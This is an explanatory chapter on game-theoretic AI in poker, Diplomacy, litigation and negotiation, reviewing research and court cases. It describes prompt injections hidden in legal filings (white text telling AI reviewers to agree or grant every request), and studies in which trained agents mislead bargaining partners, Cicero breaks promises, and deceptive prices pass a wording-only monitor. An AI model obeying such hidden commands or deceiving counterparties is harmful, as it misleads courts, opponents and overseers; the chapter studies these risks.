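The best-known poker programs did little to exploit particular opponents. In January 2017, Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The match ran for 120,000 hands over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money to keep the professionals trying (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Libratus beat each of the four individually and won overall by 147 big blinds per 1,000 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

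The poker program Libratus learned without human games, by playing a simplified version of poker against itself and gradually shifting towards moves that would have done better in earlier hands. This gave it a rough plan for the whole game. Later in a hand, it computed a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, designed to leave the opponent little or no better off than under the rough plan, whatever she did. Some earlier programs computed their strategy at this stage as if the opponent would follow the program's own plan for her, so she could exploit them by doing something else.

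The plan covered only certain bet sizes, and in the early rounds Libratus rounded other bets to a nearby size, which left small errors for the professionals to find. After each day's play, Libratus picked out first-round bet sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from those in its plan. It computed equilibrium responses overnight and added the ones that were ready by morning. Brown and Sandholm point out that these repairs work against any opponent. Libratus used the professionals' bets to find weaknesses in its own strategy, whereas an exploiting program would have looked for weaknesses in theirs. Some repairs were a partial exception because they assumed that the opponent would use a particular bet size, and Libratus relied on them only when the opponent did so most of the time.

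Libratus still bluffed, as every competitive poker strategy does. Betting only with good cards gives the hand away, but opponents will call a player who bluffs constantly. The equilibrium strategy sets how often to bluff, and a program can find that frequency by playing against itself. So a system can learn to mislead people without a model of any particular person, as long as it has hidden information and gains by winning. Without such a model, though, it can't tailor its bluffs to the opponent.

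Two years later, Pluribus extended the approach to six players, where the minimax guarantee no longer applies. Its main strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Brown and Sandholm (2019) recruited professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Thirteen of them took turns playing against one copy of Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands in total. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study everyone's habits, while Pluribus's strategy stayed fixed regardless of how its opponents played. It won by 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 25, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a standard error of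 15. The copies had no information about which player was human and could not deliberately collude against that player.

Repeated matches against the same opponents are a harder test than a single match. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first but lost as people gained experience. They suggest this may be because the programs' training methods, unlike those behind the two-player poker programs, were not guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium.

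Poker students now routinely use programs that approximate an equilibrium. The training company GTO Wizard offers one that computes its strategy during play and does not adjust to particular opponents. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last champion of the annual computer poker competition, by 194 big blinds per 1,000 hands over 150,000 hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, company researchers Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had it play 5,000 hands against each of a range of language models, and it beat them all. GPT-5.3, an earlier OpenAI model, lost the least, at 160 big blinds per 1,000 hands. GPT-4 lost 1,362, more than twice the 646 it would have lost by folding every hand.

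Two months later, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave language models expert-written advice chosen to fit each situation, such as which opening hands to raise. With this advice, GPT-5.5 lost 57 big blinds per 1,000 hands to the same program, compared with 132 without it. Much of the advice came from equilibrium theory.

These scores may understate the models' weaknesses. Provost and colleagues distinguish moves that lose money to a perfect opponent from moves that are sound but made too often or too rarely. A program that never adapts can punish only the first kind of mistake. In rock paper scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern and plays paper. The language models randomised much less than the near-equilibrium program, and the researchers think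 a player who adapted to them could probably win much more.

### When good play depends on what others expect

In Diplomacy, seven powers fight over a map of Europe and all players reveal their orders at once. In the no-press version, players cannot talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent named DORA entirely through self-play (games against itself). They started with a two-player variant, France against Austria, and invited leading human players to practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA scored 78% over 26 games after an adjustment for luck.

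The same approach gave stranger results with seven players. The table shows the average score of one agent in games against six copies of another. An evenly matched agent would score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on records of human games, and the "human-start agent" started from human games and then trained against itself.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
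| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did very badly among copies of DORA, yet a lone DORA did slightly worse than average among copies of SearchBot. DORA did better against a weaker agent that imitated human play, scoring 22.8%, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. Even two DORA agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training played poorly with each other, which suggests that DORA had not found a single right way to play.

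Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how alliances work. Players usually need each other's help to make progress. Two players may both gain by attacking a third, but one must attack while the other supports, and their orders must match exactly. Either player can take either role if both expect it. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself learns one set of habits, and then sends its support to the wrong place when it meets players with different habits. Diplomacy is still zero-sum, because the total score is fixed, but the guarantee fails because two of the seven players can gain together at a third's expense.

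This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Such a game may have several equilibria, but if each player computes one separately, the resulting pair of strategies is still an equilibrium and has the same value. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show that this can fail with more players. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but it can start from any point on the ring, so players who each compute an equilibrium alone will probably end up unevenly spaced.

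General-sum games can have the same problem with only two players. Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good equilibria, so a visitor needs to know which one local drivers follow, but not what any particular driver is like. The human-start agent seems to have gained such general knowledge, since it did far better than DORA among human-like players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning (2022)* describes a related method that penalises an equilibrium search for departing from human play. The resulting agent predicted human moves at least as well as an agent that imitated human players, and it was substantially stronger. Cicero, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy in which players talk, combined planning with a language model. Conventions matter less in six-player poker because players can win without allies,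 which may be why Pluribus did well without them.

### A brief that survives the best reply

Between the two parties, a dispute over damages is close to zero-sum, at least once they have spent their legal fees. A law firm could therefore ask its AI system for the brief that stands up best to the strongest reply the other side could honestly file. The system would choose the draft $x$ that maximises

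$$\min_y S(x, y),$$

where $y$ is a possible reply and $S$ scores how well the client's argument holds up after it. The firm could apply this standard before filing anything, for instance by having someone write or simulate the reply.

The system then gains nothing by leaving out the old precedent that hurts the client's case, since the strongest reply will include it. It also gains nothing by learning that this lawyer is overworked or bad at research. This approach has the same drawback as playing equal thirds against a weak player. Within a fixed page limit, a brief written to withstand an excellent reply may use space on points the actual lawyer would never have raised.

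A system can't examine every possible reply, however. In the France–Austria game, where a player can have more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn, DORA beat top humans, but programs trained only to beat DORA won 86% to 90% of their games against its best version. Bakhtin and colleagues find this unsurprising in a game with so many moves. There are far more possible replies to a brief, so a brief that survives every reply in a test may still have a serious weakness. The standard may also reward a bluff when one side has private information. If the client holds a damaging document that the other side has never seen, even the best available reply can't mention it. Letting the writer of the test reply see both sides' files would remove that reward, but it would also produce a more cautious brief than one written only to survive the actual opponent.

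The larger difficulty is $S$, because a judge decides who wins a lawsuit, not a fixed set of rules as in poker. Judges are not trying to make the client lose, and if the system treated the judge as another opponent, the most damaging judge would rule against every draft, so every draft would get the same score. The score must therefore still come from stated standards or from a forecast of the ruling. If it comes from a forecast, the system could ignore the opposing lawyer's weaknesses and still search for the judge's weaknesses.

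Minimax helps even less in settlement talks. Suppose both parties expect a judgment of $100,000 and each would spend $20,000 on a trial. The plaintiff would net $80,000 and the defendant would lose $120,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those figures. The plaintiff can get an average of $80,000 by going to trial, whatever the defendant does in the talks, and minimax can't guarantee more than that. A demand for $110,000 is excellent if the defendant expects to settle for that much, but it may lead to an expensive trial if the defendant expects to settle for $90,000.

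## Litigation: a judge who decides and an opponent who replies

In the damages claim above, any settlement between $80,000 and $120,000 suits both parties, but either can move those limits by changing what the trial will cost. Suppose the plaintiff plans document requests that would cost $2,000 to pursue and $15,000 to answer. At trial the plaintiff would now net $78,000 and the defendant would lose $135,000, so the midpoint of the range rises from $100,000 to $106,500, even though neither side's evidence or legal argument has improved. A system that aims at the largest recovery has a reason to make the requests even if the documents are useless.

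### How a filing affects a case

A filing can help a client in at least five ways. It can persuade the judge, leave the other side with a weaker reply, or cost the other side money and time. Any of these can make the other side readier to settle. And if a judge's staff or the opposing lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise papers or draft responses, the filing can affect what the tool produces. Call these five responses $r_1$ to $r_5$. Since a brief has no practical value apart from people's responses to it, the value of a small change in the filing is

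$$\frac{dV}{dx} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\partial V}{\partial r_k}\,\frac{dr_k}{dx}.$$

Training on wins or settlements rewards any gain in the sum, regardless of which term it came from, but courts and professional bodies treat the terms very differently. In the United States, the main limits come from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure and the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that states adapt for their lawyers.

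A brief is meant to persuade the judge, so the rules restrict only the means. Model Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of fact or law to the court. It also requires them to disclose any precedent they know of from the controlling jurisdiction that directly contradicts their client's position and that the other side has not cited. They must therefore disclose such a case from that jurisdiction even if it is old, the opposing lawyer may not find it, and leaving it out would help their client. Lawyers have no such general duty to volunteer harmful facts, which the other side usually has to ask for. Rule 3.5 bars most private communication with a judge about a pending case, which lawyers call *ex parte* communication because only one party takes part.

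A lawyer may also weaken the other side's reply by answering its best argument in advance. Rule 3.4, on fairness to the opposing party, forbids weakening that reply by unlawfully hiding evidence.

Imposing costs on an opponent is harder to regulate, because every filing does so to some degree, so the legal test is the filer's purpose. Under Federal Rule 11, whoever signs a court paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, unnecessary delay or needless expense. Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents and testimony from the other, but Rule 26(g) applies almost the same test there. Whether pressure to settle is proper depends on its source. A plaintiff may demand more because the law is on her side, and may point out that trials are expensive, but she may not make the trial more expensive to add to the pressure.

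These duties differ in how easily anyone can check them. A reader with a law library can find out whether a brief omits a controlling precedent. But a document request meant to exhaust the opponent can have the same wording as one meant to uncover evidence. If an AI system proposes the request, the lawyer who signs it may sincerely believe that it is meant to uncover evidence. The best clue to the system's reason might be its training objective, since an objective that rewards higher costs for the opponent gives the system a reason that would be improper for a lawyer under Rule 26(g). One remedy would be to score a filing only on what it achieves through argument, not on the costs it imposes on the opponent.

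### Training on a simulated verdict

Even when costs and delay don't matter, a system can search for whatever persuades the judge. Siedler (2026) studied this in *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation*, using a simulated court called the Strategic Courtroom Framework. Language models played the prosecution and the defence, often in teams of three, and each team member was told to adopt a style such as "charismatic", "quantitative" or "provocative". The sides argued for one or more rounds and then summarised their positions. Another copy of the same model, told to be a "fair, ethical" judge, read the summaries and returned a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. Siedler ran more than 7,000 trials on ten invented cases, using DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

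He then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose three styles for the defence after seeing the case and the prosecution's styles. Its reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if the verdict is not guilty} \\ -c & \text{if the verdict is guilty,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the judge's confidence. An acquittal with confidence 0.65 therefore earned 0.65. The model could not add evidence or change the law, so it could raise its reward only by changing how the defence sounded and what it chose to stress. Over 500 practice trials it moved beyond the styles on Siedler's list and invented others, such as "evidence-weaver" and "measured-skeptic". Its teams won 41.1% of their trials, compared with 37.5% for the best fixed team.

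That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 37.5% figure matches the results for teams that argued through Gemini, whereas the trained model's teams argued through DeepSeek-R1, so some of the 3.6-percentage-point gap may come from the change of model. The verdicts were also unstable. When Siedler re-evaluated identical cases, 23% of verdicts changed if the sides had argued for one round, and 8% if they had argued for three. More rounds made the verdicts steadier up to a point, but after five the sides mostly repeated themselves.

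The two models also judged differently. Gemini responded more to emotional and rhetorical styles, while DeepSeek-R1 gave steadier and more confident verdicts. If that holds more widely, a system trained with one judge model will partly learn what persuades that model, which may be of little use before another judge. Siedler also points out that when the same model argues and judges, the judge may favour phrasing like its own. The cases were simple, and even the contract and eviction disputes ended in "guilty" or "not guilty". Still, as in the coin-splitting game, a small model learned what works on its audience from the reward alone.

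*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgments of simulated courts with the real judgments in 100 Chinese civil cases, using the AI model Kimi-K2.5 to score the match. The simulated judge either ruled directly from the facts or first heard a full trial, in which a plaintiff and a defendant presented evidence and argued. The full trial raised the overall score only from 5.11 to 5.19 when Kimi-K2.5 was also the judge, and from 4.98 to 5.31 with a different judge model. It helped most with deciding who was liable. Scores were lowest for the amounts of money awarded, which parties most need to know when they negotiate a settlement. An advocate trained against such a judge would learn to exploit its mistakes as well as respond to its good judgement.

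### Forecasting a particular judge

Developers can also build forecasts from real rulings. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which several AI agents reason about a case separately and then discuss it until they agree on the likely judgment. Companies already sell American lawyers statistics on how individual judges have ruled. Lawyers have always adapted their briefs to the judge, and this often helps the court, for example when a judge likes to see the text of the statute before any argument about it. But a forecast that scores drafts by their chance of success does not distinguish changes that help the court from changes that exploit a judge's weakness for a folksy tone.

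Picking the best of many drafts also makes the forecast less reliable. If a lawyer scores forty drafts and files the one with the highest estimate, she will tend to pick a draft whose chances the forecaster has overestimated. The problem gets worse when the drafts differ from the human-written briefs in past cases, because the forecaster has seen fewer briefs like them. So a forecaster that does well on past cases can still be a poor guide to which draft to file.

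A French law of March 2019 made it a criminal offence to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks with the aim or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. This bars a firm from building a model of a named judge's habits, even if the firm would not have used it to choose between drafts. It also hinders researchers who want to find out whether judges treat similar cases alike. The law still allows forecasts of how a typical French court would respond, so a system could search for weaknesses that many judges share.

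### Rewarding burdens on the other side

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates the procedural side of litigation, without written briefs. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, asking the judge to sanction the other side, or offering to settle. Coded rules set how much each move costs and how much "burden" it puts on each party. A simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions at random, with probabilities that depend on whether the judge is permissive or strict.

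Badhe trained one system by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_t = 0.20\,\Delta(\text{opponent's burden}) - 0.01\,\Delta(\text{own cost}) - 0.01\,\Delta(\text{own burden}),$$

where $\Delta$ means the change during a turn. A further 5 points depended on who won. A unit of burden on the opponent was thus worth twenty times as much as a unit of the system's own burden, and 25 units earned as much as the bonus for winning. The formula has no separate penalty for sanctions.

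Some of the resulting games would look familiar to a litigator. In one, the plaintiff requested documents from ten people, offered to settle for $100,000, and then made two more requests, covering twelve and eight people. The defendant asked the judge for protection and had to keep responding. Each request was moderate enough to avoid a sanction. Badhe also describes how a bankruptcy filing, which halts other proceedings against the party that files, can block motions and document requests for sixty turns.

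A system rewarded for burdening its opponent will look for ways to do so, and *LegalSim* shows which moves that reward can produce. It is not evidence that AI systems become aggressive unprompted. Badhe also tested GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, without training it on the reward, but called it an "adversarial litigation strategy assistant" in its instructions and gave a bankruptcy filing as a good example of delay.

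The table compares four players. The hybrid learned to pick a broad tactic, such as delay, and GPT-4o chose the move. The rating comes from a tournament among all four. The exploit score rises with the opponent's fees and burden, relative to the player's own, and with the number of settlement offers made on a weak case. Sanctions lower it.

| Player | Win rate | Tournament rating | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant |
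|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward | 0.742 | −97.6 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid | 0.571 | 99.6 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.433 | 95.9 | 15.79 | 5.51 |
| Hand-coded rules | 0.254 | −97.9 | 40.00 | 8.34 |

The hand-coded rules had by far the highest exploit score and the lowest win rate, while the system with the highest win rate had a low exploit score. At least in this simulation, the results do not support the idea that overloading an opponent with paperwork wins cases.

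The rankings also contradict each other, since the system that won most often has almost the lowest rating. Badhe attributes this to ratings reflecting performance against every opponent. A simpler possibility is that the trained system had practised only against the hand-coded rules, and those rules were the only opponent it beat in the tournament. Its win rate and theirs add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if the 0.742 came from games between those two players. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how the system would do against other opponents.

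The exploit score divides the opponent's fees by the player's, so it can become enormous when a player spends very little. Badhe flags any game with a score of 0.6 or more, but two parties with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would each score almost 0.6 before any settlement offers were counted. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably lower the scores, but the average was 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to punish and 25.7 when the judge was most inclined to. The simulation has also never been compared with real cases.

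As one defence, Badhe proposes making a party pay more of the other side's costs when the burdens become lopsided. In the settlement example, suppose the plaintiff had to pay the $15,000 cost of answering her requests. She would then net $63,000 at trial and the defendant would lose $120,000, so the midpoint would fall to $91,500 and she would no longer gain from useless requests. A court would not have to work out her purpose or her AI system's. But the rule would also discourage a plaintiff who needed the documents from requesting them.

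### Text that only software reads

Some time before any court had to deal with the problem, Judge Schlegel's *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* described another way to influence the outcome of a case through AI tools. A PDF can contain text that software reads but people don't see, so a judge and the judge's AI assistant could read different documents. The danger comes from prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI system will process. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may obey a command in the document as if the user had given it.

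In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed papers with hidden instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and help reverse an earlier ruling by the court clerk. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court found the hidden text because the pages had odd areas of white space. After a warning, Elliott hid more text in later filings, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob clip.

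On August 6, Judge Walter Spader Jr. issued what seems to be the first American decision to punish an attempted prompt injection against a court. The court did not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect, but he held that the attempt was itself a wrong. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication because it was meant to influence the decision while the other side could neither see nor answer it. He also compared it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror. He said Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI "in plain, visible words".

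Connecticut's new AI rules cover checking a tool's output but not tampering with its input, so Spader relied on the court's inherent authority and on older duties. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that he found the conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification in the state's Practice Book, which also applies to people without lawyers. They add that a lawyer who did the same could face sanctions under Rule 11 and breach the Model Rules on candour, fairness and the administration of justice.

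Elliott called the text an audit. He told 404 Media that either no AI tool would read it, or one would and so reveal that the court was using AI. That leaves out the possibility that a tool would obey the instruction without anyone noticing, which would have harmed the defendant. Spader let the lawsuit continue but made Elliott file on paper from then on. The law firm Alston & Bird considers this enough to prevent a repeat, since the technique is digital. Elliott replied that faint text on paper could survive the court's scanning.

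Brazilian courts, which use AI much more widely, had dealt with lawyers doing this a few months earlier. On May 12 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim that contained a hidden command in white type. It told AI systems to respond to the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents, regardless of any other command. According to Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the court concluded that the lawyers were targeting the opposing party's AI tools as well as the court's. Spader's comparison with a private word to the judge does not quite fit this case, because the command could have sabotaged the defendant's own reply.

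The defendant never filed a defence, so the command had no reply to sabotage. The judge still fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about $16,000. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* quotes the judge's view that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the command worked. The judge did not fine the worker, who had no hand in drafting the claim, and upheld part of the claim.

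The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the labour appeals court for the state of Bahia, found a cruder hidden command in another case. Below the lawyer's name at the end of a worker's appeal was an instruction to grant every request. The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim plus 30,000 reais, and referred the matter to the bar association, the federal police and prosecutors. The judge who wrote the ruling wanted to fine the worker as well, but her two colleagues outvoted her. The court then decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the worker overtime.

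In both Brazilian cases, the courts' own AI tool, Galileu, flagged the hidden text. In the Parauapebas case it also kept the text from being processed, and the judge examined the passage himself before acting, according to a court statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). In a small test, 404 Media gave ChatGPT Elliott's motion and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him and reported that it had noticed and ignored the hidden text. Bush and Gray warn, however, that no technique stops every such attack. CNJ (2026), a technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice, describes the risk as no longer hypothetical, and IAB's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2026) reports a growing number of petitions with hidden commands.

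Courts can also limit what a successful attack would achieve. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, advises them to use AI for tasks such as summarising and finding information, and never to let it weigh evidence or decide a case, which leaves a hidden command less to influence. The note also includes a sample instruction to protect judges' AI tools, which tells the tool to draft a section imposing the maximum fine on whoever hid the text. This is odd, given the note's advice to leave decisions to the judge. Galileu's approach in the Parauapebas case seems better, since it reported what it had found and left the penalty to a person.

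These rulings deal with concealment, which is fairly easy to define and, with the right software, to detect. They do not cover visible wording that works well on an AI reader. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that courts differ in whether they use AI to review briefs and don't always disclose it. A lawyer may therefore not know whether an AI will read a brief. Even without that information, a system trained on outcomes could learn to write for an AI reader. If briefs with a certain structure or phrasing won more often because a court's summarising tool gave them more space, training would reinforce that wording. The opposing lawyer could read the whole brief without realising that its wording had affected the outcome.

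## Negotiation: private information and the incentive to mislead

The settlement example assumed that both parties expected the same judgment and knew each other's costs. Bargainers usually know less, and each has reasons to keep the other uncertain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler example. A seller has a kilogram of rice that she could sell on the open market for $1.00, and a buyer could get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. Any price in between benefits both. Their combined gain from trading, called the surplus, is $1.00, and the price determines only how they divide it.

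The standard "fair" division is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It picks the price $p$ that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

$$(v_B - p)(p - v_S),$$

where $v_B$ is the buyer's limit and $v_S$ the seller's. The product is largest halfway between the limits, at $1.50, so each side gains 50 cents. Working this out takes both limits, and in most negotiations each side knows only its own.

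### Why each side hides its limit

Suppose the seller names one final price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. If she knows that his limit is $2.00, she can ask $1.99. If she knows only that his limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.00 to $2.00, she sells at a price of $p$ dollars with probability $2 - p$, and her expected profit is $(p - 1)(2 - p)$. That profit is highest at $1.50, but at that price she fails to sell half the time, even though the buyer values the rice more than she does.

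The buyer's beliefs also matter. If he can make a counteroffer and thinks the seller could get $1.40 elsewhere, he won't bother offering $1.20. So a false claim about her alternatives can earn her money, even though the rice is the same.

When both limits are private, both sides have an incentive to mislead. In a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983, the seller writes down an asking price and the buyer a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.00 to $2.00. If both wrote down their true limits, they would make every worthwhile trade and split the gain evenly. But a seller who asks for slightly more than her limit raises the price of every deal that still goes through.

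In the best-known equilibrium of this game, a seller with a limit of $1.00 asks $1.25 and a buyer with a limit of $2.00 bids $1.75. They still trade at $1.50, so the exaggerations cancel out. But a seller with a limit of $1.40 asks about $1.52 and a buyer with a limit of $1.60 bids about $1.48, so they miss a deal worth 20 cents. The same happens whenever the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by less than 25 cents.

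Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that a better procedure can't fully solve the problem. Suppose both parties' limits are private and nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Then no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both parties are free to walk away, no outsider adds money, and people reveal their limits only when doing so benefits them.

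### What language models do with private limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had AI agents bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller each sent a price and a message, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the bid reached the asking price. Each of five models played 320 games against a copy of itself. In some games both agents knew the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum price, in some only one agent knew both limits, and in the rest each knew its own limit and a range for the other's.

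GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, also rated how honest the agents were about their own limits. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even at a cost. The table covers the games in which only one agent knew both limits, and its percentages are shares of the available surplus.

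| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Every model scored well below 2 when it had the better information. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Despite the misleading talk, the uninformed side took more of the surplus in every row, whereas economists would expect the informed side to take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agents opened with demanding offers and the informed agents gradually moved towards them. An agent that knows a deal is available may also be more willing to concede to get it. None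 of the models had trained on this game, so their habit of misleading came from earlier training or from the instruction to bargain.

The game left out the hardest part of bargaining, because a deal was always worthwhile. For rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 would have suited both every time, and an agent could have proposed it without revealing its own limit.

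### Training on the deal

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the share of the surplus it won, or zero if there was no deal. When they trained only the buyer, the price in games like those it had trained on fell by about 0.45 of the surplus. When they trained only the seller, the price rose by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the learning algorithm. Honesty also fell, by about 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. With one algorithm, the seller's average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal.

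The reward depended on how the other side reacted, as it did for the model that learned to lie about rock-paper-scissors. Misleading offers were one way to raise it, even though nobody had specifically rewarded deception.

When a single model learned to play both roles against itself, the two equally trained sides did not keep each other in check. The results favoured the seller, more talks failed, and total gains fell by up to 0.14 of the surplus compared with the untrained model. In a sample game, the trained agents' prices had moved past the other side's limit, but their messages were still bland pleasantries much like those of the untrained agents, so a monitor that checked only the wording would have found little wrong.

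This evidence comes from one small model that could not reason at length before answering and traded goods worth a few dollars with no memory of earlier deals. But the same pattern appeared nine years earlier in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which agents divided a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, which totaled 10 points. An agent that only imitated 5,808 conversations between people was fluent but gave in too easily. The researchers improved it by training it on its score and having it plan ahead. To plan, it drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

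This case resembles the earlier example of the law office with forty drafts. The agents feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it in return for something they wanted. The people in the data were mostly honest, so an agent that copied them would seldom produce a deceptive message, but such a message could still earn a high score.

When they reached a deal with a person, the agent with both improvements averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1, while the imitator averaged 6.2 to the person's 7.6. But the improved agent reached agreement in only 57.2% of its conversations with people, compared with 76.5% for the imitator. With failed talks counted as zero, the improved agent averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7. It had done far better against the imitator, averaging 8.3 points and reaching agreement 94.4% of the time.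 It had also trained against the imitator, and people turned out to be less patient.

### Cicero's promises

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta tried to build an agent, Cicero, that could win at Diplomacy while being honest in its private talks with other players before each turn. A planning module predicts what everyone will do, then chooses a move for Cicero and a move for Cicero to encourage the other player to make. A language model writes a message that fits those moves, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would be strategically poor. The language model learned to match its words to planned moves using labels from another model, which was trained only on cases where players seemed truthful about their orders. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human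 average.

Honesty here means that a message matches the move Cicero plans at that moment. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so it can make a sincere promise and break it by the end of the turn. The filters also select messages partly for their consequences, since Meta (2022) lists "maximize value" among the filters' purposes.

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them, Mike Lewis, said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game logs and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, after a ten-minute outage,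 Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The remark about a girlfriend was probably an imitation of the human players' chat, and since it wasn't about any move, a rule that ties messages to moves did not cover it. The promise to England did concern a move, and Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it made the promise. Their definition of deception also requires less than Lewis's claim does, since it includes any regular pattern of creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system intends it.

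An agent that keeps its word more often than its rivals still may not be believed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that a program was playing. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers' software detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, against 1.5% of people's messages to one another, though the software was crude and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. Players nevertheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people.

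Cicero also persuaded people about half as often as other people did, succeeding in 10.9% of attempts compared with 21.1%. In games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero seems to have won mainly through tactics, so its partial honesty may have hurt its results little. The same rule could hurt a negotiator more if it could use only words and prices.

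### Warm agents and ruthless ones

In the largest test of AI negotiators so far, pushing hard lost deals, as Lewis and colleagues had found with people. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Warm agents, which were friendly and attentive to the other side, did better on average because they reached more deals. When talks ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the lease and job negotiations, and dominant agents took more.

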